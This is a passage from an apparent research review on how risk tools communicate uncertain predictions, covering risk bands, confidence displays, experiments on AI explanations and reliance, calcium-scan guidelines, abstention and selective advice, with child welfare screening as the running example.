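The Five-Level system is a common set of risk levels for American corrections, from the Justice Center of the Council of State Governments. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* describes people in the middle level, Level III, as having a 30 to 49 percent chance of reoffending within two years. The medium band on FoVOx ends at 20 percent. The Five-Level system counts any new offence and FoVOx counts only violence, so their bands shouldn't match exactly, but a judge who is used to one could badly misread the other.

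Different tools can also rate the same person differently. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, give the example of *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which a three-category tool rated Gordon's risk of another sexual offence as high and a five-category tool rated it as average. Blais and colleagues cite a comparison of four such tools in a forensic hospital, where pairs of tools put patients in the same category between 23.2 and 71.4 percent of the time, with a median of 46.7 percent. Some of this difference comes from the tools' different questions, so better labels would not remove all of it.

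Professionals also disagree about what the words mean. The 60 clinicians in the study by Hilton and colleagues interpreted the same risk terms differently. In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich (2018) reports that judges and practitioners prefer categories to numbers, even though there is no consensus about what level of risk a term such as "high risk" represents.

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to these labels. They asked 309 judges, probation officers and other juvenile court staff about an imaginary 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The description rated his risk as low, moderate, high or very high, chosen at random. Participants estimated his chance of reoffending and said how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

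The label had no significant direct relationship with placement. Participants gave higher probability estimates for higher labels, and those who gave higher estimates were more inclined towards placement. They apparently translated the label into their own probability and acted on that, so an officer who read "moderate" as 20 percent and another who read it as 50 percent could make different recommendations for the same boy.

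Many participants also did not take in the label. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed at least one question about basic facts of the case, and 123 of them answered the question about the risk level incorrectly.

### Do bands improve decisions?

The best argument for bands is that a shared set could make decisions more consistent. To fit a tool to the Five-Level system, researchers need scores and two years of outcomes for at least 500 to 1,000 people, including 100 who reoffended. They then calculate the reoffending rate for each score, find the score that matches the average person in the justice system, and set the other levels around it. Blais and colleagues report that two tools for sexual offenders agreed with each other more often when they used these levels than when they used their original categories.

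A standard level can also come with a standard response. Someone in Level III, the middle level, should get 100 to 200 hours of treatment and considerable monitoring. A yellow "medium" with no recommended response gives a caseworker much less guidance.

But the meaning of even a standard level can change. Blais and colleagues set the average for BARR-2002R at a reoffending rate of 21.6 percent, based on 16,782 men under supervision in Ontario. The original Five-Level system would put that rate in Level II.

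There is much less evidence that bands lead to better decisions. When Hilton and colleagues added risk words to numerical probabilities, clinicians' hypothetical decisions did not change. In the western county, the change from orange to red affected decisions even though the risk was almost the same.

Sivak and colleagues recommend showing percentages instead of relying on bands, because bands are less precise and readers interpret them in different ways. If staff want a label, the agency can put one beside the percentage and set the band boundaries where the recommended action changes.

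### A display that empties the middle

A display can also make a prediction in the middle look like no prediction at all. In the knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues, students saw the AI's diagnosis with a "confidence" percentage. If *p* is the probability of arthritis that the AI calculated, the percentage was

$$c = |2p - 1| \times 100\%$$

For *p* = 0.6, this is |1.2 − 1|, or 20 percent.

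| Probability of arthritis | Diagnosis shown | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Positive | 90% |
| 0.6 | Positive | 20% |
| 0.5 | On the boundary | 0% |
| 0.4 | Negative | 20% |

A student who saw "positive" with 20 percent confidence might conclude that the AI was probably wrong, but if its probabilities were well calibrated, it would be right 60 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.5 the student would see 0 percent confidence, even though an estimated even chance of arthritis is informative if the disease is rare. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that students may have misread the confidence figure, but they did not test how students understood it.

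The formula measures how far a probability is from 50 percent, which is the right reference point only if both kinds of error are equally bad. In child welfare, it would show the least confidence for the children at highest risk. A child with a 7 percent chance of placement would appear as "no placement, 86 percent confidence". A child with a score of 20 in the unnamed Colorado county, and so a 48 percent chance, would appear as "no placement, 4 percent confidence".

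### Redesigning the screen for a 12

Suppose that a 12 stands for a 7 percent chance of placement, that the average reported child has the same chance, and that the county has agreed on a threshold of 10 percent. These numbers are invented. Instead of "12 out of 20" on a dial, the screen could show:

- **Chance:** Of 100 children with this score, about 7 enter foster care within two years and 93 do not (7 percent).
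- **Average:** For all reported children in this county, the figure is also 7 in 100.
- **County threshold:** Lean towards investigating at 10 in 100 or more, after considering the new allegation.
- **Rank:** This child's score is 12 out of 20, higher than the scores of 55 percent of reported children.
- **Not included:** The score is based on past records and does not use the new allegation.

A caseworker may wonder how a child can rank above 55 percent of other children yet have only an average chance. If that takes too long to explain in a meeting, the county should stop showing the rank, because the decision doesn't depend on it.

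The threshold applies to the team's final estimate, so a worrying allegation can still justify investigating a case with a 7 percent score. The county would have to set the threshold in terms of placement, which is only a proxy for harm.

Experiments support some parts of this screen, but only indirectly:

| Part of the screen | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| "7 in 100" | Frequencies made some clinicians more cautious about violence | The effect on caseworkers, and at risks this low |
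| Both outcomes | Commitment decisions changed with the outcome described | Whether showing both removes the effect |
| Average | Comparisons changed how shoppers and clinicians judged a number or a group | Whether an average helps with a mid-range score |
| Threshold | Crossing from orange to red changed screening decisions | Whether a stated threshold improves decisions |
| Rank | Some Douglas County staff dismissed middle scores on a dial | Whether the same staff would use a percentage |

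A county could test the whole screen with a design like that of Ruback and colleagues. They recruited 200 judges, lawyers, probation officers and other court staff, who each read six real cases and estimated the chance of a new arrest. Participants then saw the offender's risk score, with the rearrest rates for all scores in either a table or a bar graph, and estimated the chance again before choosing a sentence. If caseworkers did the same, their second estimates would show whether they had understood a score of 12. The county would still need to ask them for a decision, because caseworkers can learn what a 12 means and make the same choice as before.

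## Do explanations improve decisions on uncertain cases?

Explanations improve decisions on some tasks, but there is little evidence that they help when a prediction is uncertain. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from a language model helped students with logic problems but not with visual puzzles. No study appears to have compared the decisions professionals make when they see a mid-range risk score with and without an explanation.

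### How to measure reliance

An explanation can make people follow a tool more often without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 60 problems out of 100. Someone who copies every answer will also be right on 60. This person shows no underreliance, which means disregarding the AI when it is right, but does show overreliance, which means following it when it is wrong, on the other 40. A researcher who measured only how often people agreed with the AI would not detect this overreliance.

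Cohen and colleagues therefore measure two things separately. Agreement with correct advice, *A*, is the share of the AI's correct answers that a person accepts. Recovery from wrong advice, *R*, is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects in favour of the right one. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = aA + (1-a)R$$

The copier has an *A* of 1 and an *R* of 0, so their accuracy equals the AI's. To be more accurate than the AI, a person has to fix more mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its correct answers.

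These rates still don't show whether the advice changed anything, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, people answered both before and after they saw the advice. With both answers, researchers can count how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Douglas County teams also deliberated before they opened the score, so the county could have measured reliance this way if teams had written down their first decision.

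None of these measures suits a risk score very well, because a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. If a child with a 7 percent chance of placement enters care, the 7 percent may still have been accurate. When people give probabilities themselves, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between each estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't):

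$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

### Visual puzzles and logic problems

Cohen and colleagues gave 100 science and engineering students ten difficult visual puzzles each. Every puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the student picks the missing panel from eight choices. One group of 20 worked alone. A second group saw the AI's answer. The other three groups saw its answer along with, respectively, a language model's explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction, and the AI's probability for each choice. The researchers selected the puzzles so that every group shown the AI's answers saw six right answers and four wrong ones.

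Students working alone got 24.6 percent of the puzzles right, while those with any of the four kinds of AI support got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. The four kinds did not differ significantly, and most of the benefit came from seeing the answer.

In a separate experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right on six. This time one group saw explanations written by human experts, and no group worked alone.

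| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic problems | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic problems | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
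| Logic problems | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic problems | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0 percent follows from the formula above.)

On the visual puzzles, students who saw explanations recovered from fewer than half as many of the AI's errors as students who saw probabilities. This is weak evidence against explanations, because the differences in recovery across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the differences in agreement were further from it. The two groups also saw answers from different AIs. The explained answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model much weaker than current ones, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this type. Students who saw explanations may have recovered from fewer errors because Claude's mistakes were harder to spot.

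On the logic problems, students who saw explanations from a language model (ChatGPT-5) were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and seem to have caught more of its wrong ones, though the paper reports the same test statistic for this second result as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. They still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

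Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation matters. Readers can compare a written argument with a written question and look for the step that fails, but they have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The probabilities also differed in quality. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the logic experiment provides little evidence about how people would use well-calibrated probabilities.

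The formula also shows why an explanation could help with confident predictions and do harm with uncertain ones. Suppose the differences on the visual puzzles are real. Compared with probabilities, explanations raised agreement by 8.4 percentage points and lowered recovery by 21.3. The net effect on accuracy is

$$8.4a - 21.3(1-a)$$

which is zero when *a* is about 0.72. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, students would do about 5 points better with explanations than with probabilities. If the AI was right half the time, they would do about 6 points worse. This assumes that people would accept and reject answers at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy, which they might not if they knew how accurate it was. On the logic problems explanations raised both rates, so by the same reasoning they would help at any level of accuracy.

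In Douglas County, a persuasive explanation would be riskiest for children who score 20, because their chance of placement is closest to 50 percent.

### What clinicians did with different kinds of information

Students solving puzzles face a very different task from professionals making decisions about a patient or a family. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams at work, then asked 25 physicians, all in specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each physician worked through four complex cases, three of them with AI support. The researchers divided this support into eight kinds of information, such as a risk score, a suggested treatment, or how often other clinicians had chosen a treatment for similar patients.

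Two of the eight resemble reasons for a score. One listed the features that made a patient typical of similar past cases, and the researchers saw no sign that it influenced anyone. The other listed unusual features, and for one patient it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan showed none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction, decided that the old problem had resolved, and became more willing to give fluids. If caseworkers respond similarly, a list of reasons would influence their decision more for a child whose record contains strong opposing facts than for one with an ordinary record, even if both score 12.

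Moderate risk scores were also useful in this study. The screen gave one patient about an even chance of needing drugs to raise her blood pressure. A physician agreed, and proposed giving her a small, fast dose of fluid to see how she responded. The moderate score gave the physician a reason to find out more, whereas very high and low scores tended to confirm physicians' existing plans. A Douglas County team that saw an 8 after an inconclusive discussion had no similar test to try. The physician's score also indicated a probability close to 50 percent, unlike the mid-range scores in Colorado.

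The study described how physicians reasoned but did not measure whether they chose better treatments. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, but for only sixteen clinicians, including nurses and students. The tool it tested, AICare, plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it, and adds a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with the tool and five from plain records. Kidney specialists estimated the chance of death within a year, and obstetricians estimated the chance of premature birth.

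With AICare, clinicians reported less mental effort (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their assessments (p = 0.018). Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them, all at one kidney department. Their accuracy rose from 62.5 percent (25 of 40 assessments) to 72.5 percent (29 of 40; p = 0.619). The five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct assessments to 20, while the three juniors fell from 11 to 9. None of these changes in accuracy was statistically significant.

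Even a much larger version of this study couldn't show whether explanations help, because the plain records came without a prediction. Any benefit could have come from the risk estimate alone. The scoring also failed to separate mid-range estimates from extreme ones. Clinicians chose one of four risk bands, but the researchers counted everything below 50 percent as "low". If a patient died, a clinician who had put the risk at 40 percent was therefore scored as just as wrong as one who had put it at 5 percent.

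### The cost of checking an explanation

Researchers had hoped that people who could see an AI's reasons would notice when those reasons were bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with AIs that were right 75 to 87 percent of the time. Kornowicz's summary of the result, in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), is that recommendations improved people's performance and explanations added nothing further. The 2026 logic experiment used expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, and Cohen and colleagues again report no significant gain from them over the AI's answer alone.

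Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason in 2023. As Kornowicz describes their account, people weigh the effort of working through a recommendation and its explanation against what they expect to gain, so overreliance can be a deliberate choice rather than a lapse. A simple version of the calculation is that checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-a)\,d\,V > c$$

where $1-a$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake and lead to the right answer, *V* is the value of avoiding it, and *c* is the effort of checking. Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels for each right answer. If checking catches half of all mistakes, it is worth 0.25 shekels on average when the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and 2 shekels when it is right 60 percent of the time. A student who checks only the doubtful answers is being quite sensible.

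By this reasoning, explanations should help most with uncertain predictions, as long as they make mistakes easier to catch. But a list of reasons for a risk score gives a reader much less to check than a logic problem, which contains everything needed to test the argument. A caseworker can confirm that a family has six earlier reports, but can't tell from the list whether six reports justify the weight the model gives them. Such a list would help staff catch errors in the records but do little to reveal errors in the model.

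In their review, Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance from explanations that list influential features, explanations that show similar examples, or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Second opinions did better, as did designs that make people think before they accept advice. However, each of these conclusions rests on only one to three experiments, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices, who may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad reason.

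### Low-confidence predictions

A few experiments separate the AI's confident predictions from its uncertain ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, started from the idea that when a model is unsure, no single fact may stand out in a list of how much each one contributed to the prediction. People who see such a list could then recognise that they should rely on their own judgement, so explanations would be most useful where the prediction is weakest.

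In one study, participants with help from an AI predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. The cases were chosen to span the AI's range of confidence. Explanations did not detectably improve participants' ability to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones, or the accuracy of their answers. Telling them how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people did help them judge when to rely on it. But their final answers were still no more accurate, possibly because the cases that were hard for people were also hard for the AI.

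The idea also fails when strong facts cancel out, as they did for the second of the two children with a score of 12. That child's list would be full of long bars, so nothing about it would look weak.

An explanation can also show what affected the AI's certainty. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people recruited online judged whether claims were true, with help from an AI that gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group also saw which parts of the evidence had most affected the verdict, another saw which parts had most affected the AI's certainty, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone received both correct and incorrect verdicts, some with high certainty and some with low.

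*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment. People rated their confidence in their own decisions at nearly 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high, and at 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their confidence or to how much they thought they had relied on the AI. People seem to have learned from the percentage that the AI was unsure, and learning why did not make them any more or less cautious. Explanations could still have made their decisions better or worse without changing their confidence.

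Neither experiment involved professionals or a rare event. The radiology experiment did involve professionals and broke down its results by the AI's predicted probability, but it showed them predictions without reasons. So whether reasons would help a caseworker who sees a score of 12 remains untested.

### Evidence for and against each option

Some researchers think that decision-support tools shouldn't make recommendations at all. Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that when a tool recommends an answer and then justifies it, the user can only accept or reject it. He proposes "evaluative AI", which helps the user rule out unlikely possibilities and then provides evidence for and against whichever of the others the user wants to examine. For example, a diagnostic tool of this kind would show diseases A and C as the most likely candidates and let the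 doctor look into both, rather than giving A as the diagnosis.

The design is appealing for close calls. If a county leans towards investigating once the chance of placement reaches 10 percent, a tool that gives recommendations will advise opposite actions for a child at 9 percent and one at 11, even if their records are nearly the same. Two columns of evidence would show a team how similar the cases are.

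*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the first test of the design, in two experiments that compared it with two alternatives, a recommendation plus an explanation and an explanation alone. The experiments measured the strength of each piece of evidence by its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. The score of 8 that multiplied the odds of harm by 0.41 would have a weight of −0.89. Participants used six facts about a house to class its price as low, medium or high. According to Kornowicz, when they saw evidence for and against each class, they made better decisions without taking longer, and they paid attention to how uncertain the model was.

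Kornowicz's own experiment found no such benefit. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each stranger. The AI was a logistic regression, and the evidence for and against was a list of feature contributions sorted by sign, much like the risk factors and protective factors that Sibyl showed to screeners. Some participants saw this evidence immediately, while those in the "evaluative AI" group had to click to open it.

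| Support | Average Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The evaluative group did worst, not much better than someone who answers 50 percent every time. But the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), and an average over four guesses per person is very noisy. All three groups with evidence did take significantly longer than those with only a recommendation, for no detectable gain. People may also not look at evidence if they have to ask for it, since only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened both lists for every stranger.

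The number of facts may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Most people can weigh six facts in their heads, but weighing 20 is much harder, and the Douglas County model can use up to 460. Someone would have to choose which ones to show, and for a child with a mid-range score, that choice could determine whether the evidence for higher or lower risk looked stronger.

The largest related test with professionals, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), also favours simple advice. It gave 228 intensive care physicians up to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments that five experts had rated. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, and a third saw one to three treatments to avoid.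 Every physician also decided one case without the AI.

Physicians chose one of the experts' top-rated treatments 47.1 percent of the time without help, 56.3 percent with a recommendation, 47.9 percent with several options and 42.9 percent with options to avoid. None of the three formats differed significantly from no help, though the recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and physicians did significantly better with it than with options to avoid (p = 0.002). One physician shown several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The study did not test Miller's full proposal, because the options came without evidence for or against them. Still, the results count against the assumption that professionals think better about hard cases when a tool withholds its recommendation.

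The recommendations were poor enough that physicians who always followed them would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians who received a bad recommendation often seem to have moved part of the way towards it, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs. These compromises were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that disagreeing with the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

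A Douglas County team must either screen a report in or screen it out, so it cannot follow advice partway. If the advice were bad, the team could only accept or reject it, which is the choice Miller objects to. Evidence for and against might therefore be more useful in child welfare than it was in intensive care. But with the Colorado models, that evidence would not include the new allegation, which is often what makes the case uncertain.

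### When an explanation sounds surer than the prediction

A fluent explanation can make a weak prediction seem well founded. Cohen and colleagues tested for this in a third study, in which 27 students solved visual puzzles. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answers each time.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
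|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. When a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, 33.7 percent of answers were right both before and after the explanation. These results combine written explanations with heatmaps, so fluent prose can't be the only cause.

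Fluent explanations don't reliably make people overconfident. The rise in confidence was only 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and other experiments have not found one. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people were slightly more confident with an AI than without one, but explanations did not raise their confidence further. The fact-checking experiment found no effect either. In the larger visual puzzle experiment, students who read explanations rated their trust in the AI at 3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.54 among those who saw probabilities, though the ratings did not differ significantly.

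The danger may still be greater for a mid-range score, because some of the factors behind it can raise the risk while others lower it, and the writer chooses which to emphasise. The second child in the earlier example has a 7.4 percent chance of placement. The six earlier reports and the earlier placement raise the log-odds by 1.98, while the child's age and the long gap since the last report lower them by 1.90. If a paragraph accurately described only the first two facts, a reader who added them to the baseline would estimate a 35 percent chance, compared with about 1 percent if it mentioned only the other two.

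Few caseworkers would do this sum, but they might form the same impression. Explanations often list only the largest contributions, and for this child a list of two would contain the gap and the placement, which nearly cancel out. With slightly different numbers, both could move the score in the same direction. Before showing staff such paragraphs, a county could test for this problem by giving two groups the same score and the same four facts, with the alarming facts first for one group and the reassuring facts first for the other. If the groups estimated different risks, the order of the facts would be affecting their judgement.

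## What else can a tool do when its prediction is uncertain?

A tool can send uncertain cases for a further test, hold back predictions that might mislead, or list the outcomes it can't rule out. Doctors use the first approach for heart disease, where a scan can distinguish between patients with similar risk scores. In experiments, holding back some predictions gave better results than showing them all, but people missed more cases that needed action than they did with no tool.

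### A middle band with its own next step

In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association issued a guideline on cholesterol that attaches an action to mid-range risk. Doctors first estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, using a set of equations called PREVENT. They then decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, give the bands for people without known heart disease:

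| Band | Ten-year risk | Advice on statins |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 3% | Usually lifestyle changes only |
| Borderline | 3% to under 5% | Reasonable after a discussion |
| Intermediate | 5% to under 10% | Recommended |
| High | 10% or more | Recommended, at high intensity |

Murphy, Hershey and colleagues applied these bands to 6,098 middle-aged and older Americans in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (2026), and 46 percent fell into the middle two. If a patient in those two bands and their doctor are still unsure about a statin, they can use a coronary calcium scan. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026) recommends the scan selectively for men over 40 and women over 45. It adds new evidence because it measures calcium in the heart's arteries, which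 PREVENT doesn't use.

Take an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman with a 4 percent risk who doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and would rather not take a daily pill. In Murphy and colleagues' data, about 3.8 percent of people in the borderline band had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but only 2.4 percent of those with no calcium did. A calcium score of zero therefore multiplies the odds by

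$$\frac{0.024/0.976}{0.038/0.962} \approx 0.62$$

which lowers her risk from 4 to 2.5 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The advice comes from Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline.

| Calcium score | Share of borderline patients | Observed ten-year rate | Her new estimate | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 2.4% | 2.5% | Reasonable to wait and rescan in 3 to 7 years |
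| 1 to 99 | 26% | 3.6% | 3.8% | Start a statin |
| 100 or more | 19% | 8.4% | 8.7% | Start a statin, with more reason |

The scan hardly changes the risk estimate for the roughly one-quarter of borderline patients who score from 1 to 99, but the guideline still offers them a clear recommendation because it treats any calcium as a reason to start treatment. According to Guideline Central, trials found that statins do more good than harm once the ten-year risk reaches 3 percent. Only a score of zero would put this woman below that threshold, and even then the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval around the 2.4 percent that runs from 1.4 to 3.9.

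For patients at intermediate risk, a calcium score of zero is harder to interpret. Rikhi and Shapiro (2026), in *The Role of Coronary Artery Calcium in Statin Eligibility*, found 5.9 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 person-years among those without calcium. That is roughly 6 percent over ten years, still above the guideline's 5 percent threshold for recommending a statin. They conclude that a zero should not generally be used to withhold statins from people who already qualify for them. Under the guideline, however, such patients may reasonably wait if they prefer to and have no other major risk factor.

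Scanning everyone would add little. Northwestern University's *The heart calcium scan is popular. Will it help you?* (2026) reports that, in a study of the same cohort, calcium scores raised PREVENT's AUC-like measure of discrimination only from 0.73 to 0.75. Patients at high risk should take a statin whatever the scan shows, and most patients at low risk don't need one. The benefit was larger for patients between these two groups. HealthDay's *Addition of CAC to PREVENT-ASCVD Equations May Improve Predictive Utility* (2026) reports rates for borderline patients ranging from 1.9 percent with no calcium to 14.3 percent with a score of 300 or more.

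All three studies used the same cohort, whose members had also contributed data to PREVENT, so they aren't independent confirmation of one another. They also show only that the scan improves prediction. The best test of whether it improves health is a randomised trial of 5,772 patients, which the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported in August. Doctors received advice on statins based on either a calcium scan or an older risk calculator. After about four years, 2.7 percent of patients in each group had died or had a heart attack, stroke or artery procedure. There were too few events to establish that the scan was at least as good as the calculator. The calculator led to more than three times as many recommendations to start a statin, but patients were much more likely to keep taking one if the advice came from a scan (62 percent versus 23 percent). The trial scanned patients across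 the whole range of risk, so it doesn't show what happens when doctors scan only patients in the middle of that range.

### Why a screening team can't simply copy this

The woman with a 4 percent risk can wait a few weeks for a scan, because her risk is spread over ten years. But a child named in a report may be in danger tonight, and the Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied could not postpone the decision or order a test.

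The nearest substitute is probably a phone call, for example to the child's school. Suppose a team puts the chance of harm at 8 percent, investigates above 10 percent, and can make a call that is as informative as the calcium scan. A reassuring answer would multiply the odds by 0.62 and lower the estimate to 5 percent. A worrying one would multiply them by 2.3 and raise it to 17 percent, which is high enough to investigate, so the call could change the decision. If the team started at 2 percent, a worrying answer would raise the estimate to only 4.5 percent, still below the threshold, so the call would take time without changing the decision.

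An agency could therefore attach an instruction such as "call the school before deciding" to estimates near its threshold. The call would have to fit into the morning's meeting, and someone would have to check that it helps distinguish children at higher risk from those at lower risk. The calcium scan is supported by ten years of outcome data, but nobody seems to have collected similar data on calls to schools.

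### Declining to predict

A tool can also withhold its prediction, which researchers call abstention. C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile in the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters. Suppose each wrong prediction costs 1 and each abstention costs $d$. If the chance of an event is $p$, predicting the likelier outcome has an expected cost of $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. Under Chow's rule, the tool should abstain when

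$$\min(p,\,1-p) > d$$

With $d$ at 0.3, the tool abstains when the predicted risk is between 30 and 70 percent. With $d$ at 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because a coin flip would do no worse on average than abstaining.

Like the confidence percentages in the knee X-ray experiment, this version treats the two errors as equally bad, so in child welfare it would withhold predictions about the children at highest risk. If a needless investigation costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed case costs $C_{FN}$, abstaining is cheapest when

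$$\frac{d}{C_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{d}{C_{FP}}$$

With a missed case nine times as bad as a needless investigation, as in the earlier example with a 10 percent threshold, the range depends heavily on $d$:

| Cost of abstaining, in needless investigations | Range in which the tool abstains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None |
| 0.8 | 9% to 20% |
| 0.5 | 6% to 50% |
| 0.2 | 2% to 80% |

The tool abstains only on a narrow band of scores around the decision threshold when the penalty for abstaining is high. When the penalty is low, the range covers most of the children whom staff might worry about, and a tool that withheld all of those scores would be nearly useless.

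Choosing $d$ is the hard part. The value has to include the staff time that an abstention uses and the mistakes people make without the prediction. Those mistakes are more likely in some cases than in others, so a single value can't be right for all cases.

### Leaving some cases to people

Deferral replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well a person would do. Let $r_M$ be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, $r_H$ the chance that a person would be, and $c$ the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The tool leaves the case to the person when

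$$r_H + c < r_M$$

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about each of two X-rays, and $c$ is 0.05. A radiologist would misread the first 10 percent of the time and the second 40 percent of the time. The first should go to the radiologist, since 0.10 + 0.05 is less than 0.30, and the model should keep the second, since 0.40 + 0.05 is more. Chow's rule would treat the two X-rays the same because the model is equally likely to be wrong about each.

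To build such a tool, developers need past cases that include the records, the decision a person made without the tool, and the correct answer. They fit one model to predict the outcome and another to predict when people get it right, then send each new case to the first model or a person, whichever is likely to do better. They can also train the two models together, so that the first becomes especially good at the cases it will handle. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same principle to measured human errors when they divided chest X-rays between radiologists and an AI.

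Child welfare agencies can't easily use deferral in this form, because their staff make every decision. They also have poor data for training the second model, since an investigation that prevents harm can look mistaken in the records.

### Showing the score only when it might help

Even when a person makes every decision, the tool can show its predictions selectively. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release, first making each estimate unaided. A second model then used the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the worker's own to determine whether to show the algorithm's. Noti and Chen had trained this model on 6,250 earlier predictions, labelled by whether the algorithm or the person had been closer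 to the truth.

The selective policy showed advice in 37 percent of cases. Noti and Chen compared it with four alternatives, including a "perfect" policy that used the real outcomes to show advice only when the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's. The accuracy score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. An estimate above 30 percent counts as "high risk".

| When workers saw advice | Accuracy score | Safe defendants called high risk | Risky defendants called low risk |
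|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Selective policy | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Perfect policy | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Workers did slightly but statistically significantly better under the selective policy than when they always saw advice, and they performed about as well as the algorithm. They did worse when advice was shown at random than when it was always shown, so the gain came from choosing the right cases. Workers also paid more attention to advice when it was rare. They adopted it unchanged 74 percent of the time under the selective policy, compared with 31 percent when they always saw it. Within the random group, those who happened to get less advice were more likely to follow it.

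Constant advice had another drawback. The algorithm never estimated zero, and workers who always saw its advice almost stopped doing so themselves, although their zeros had been more accurate than their other estimates. Under the selective policy, workers still estimated zero in 11 percent of cases.

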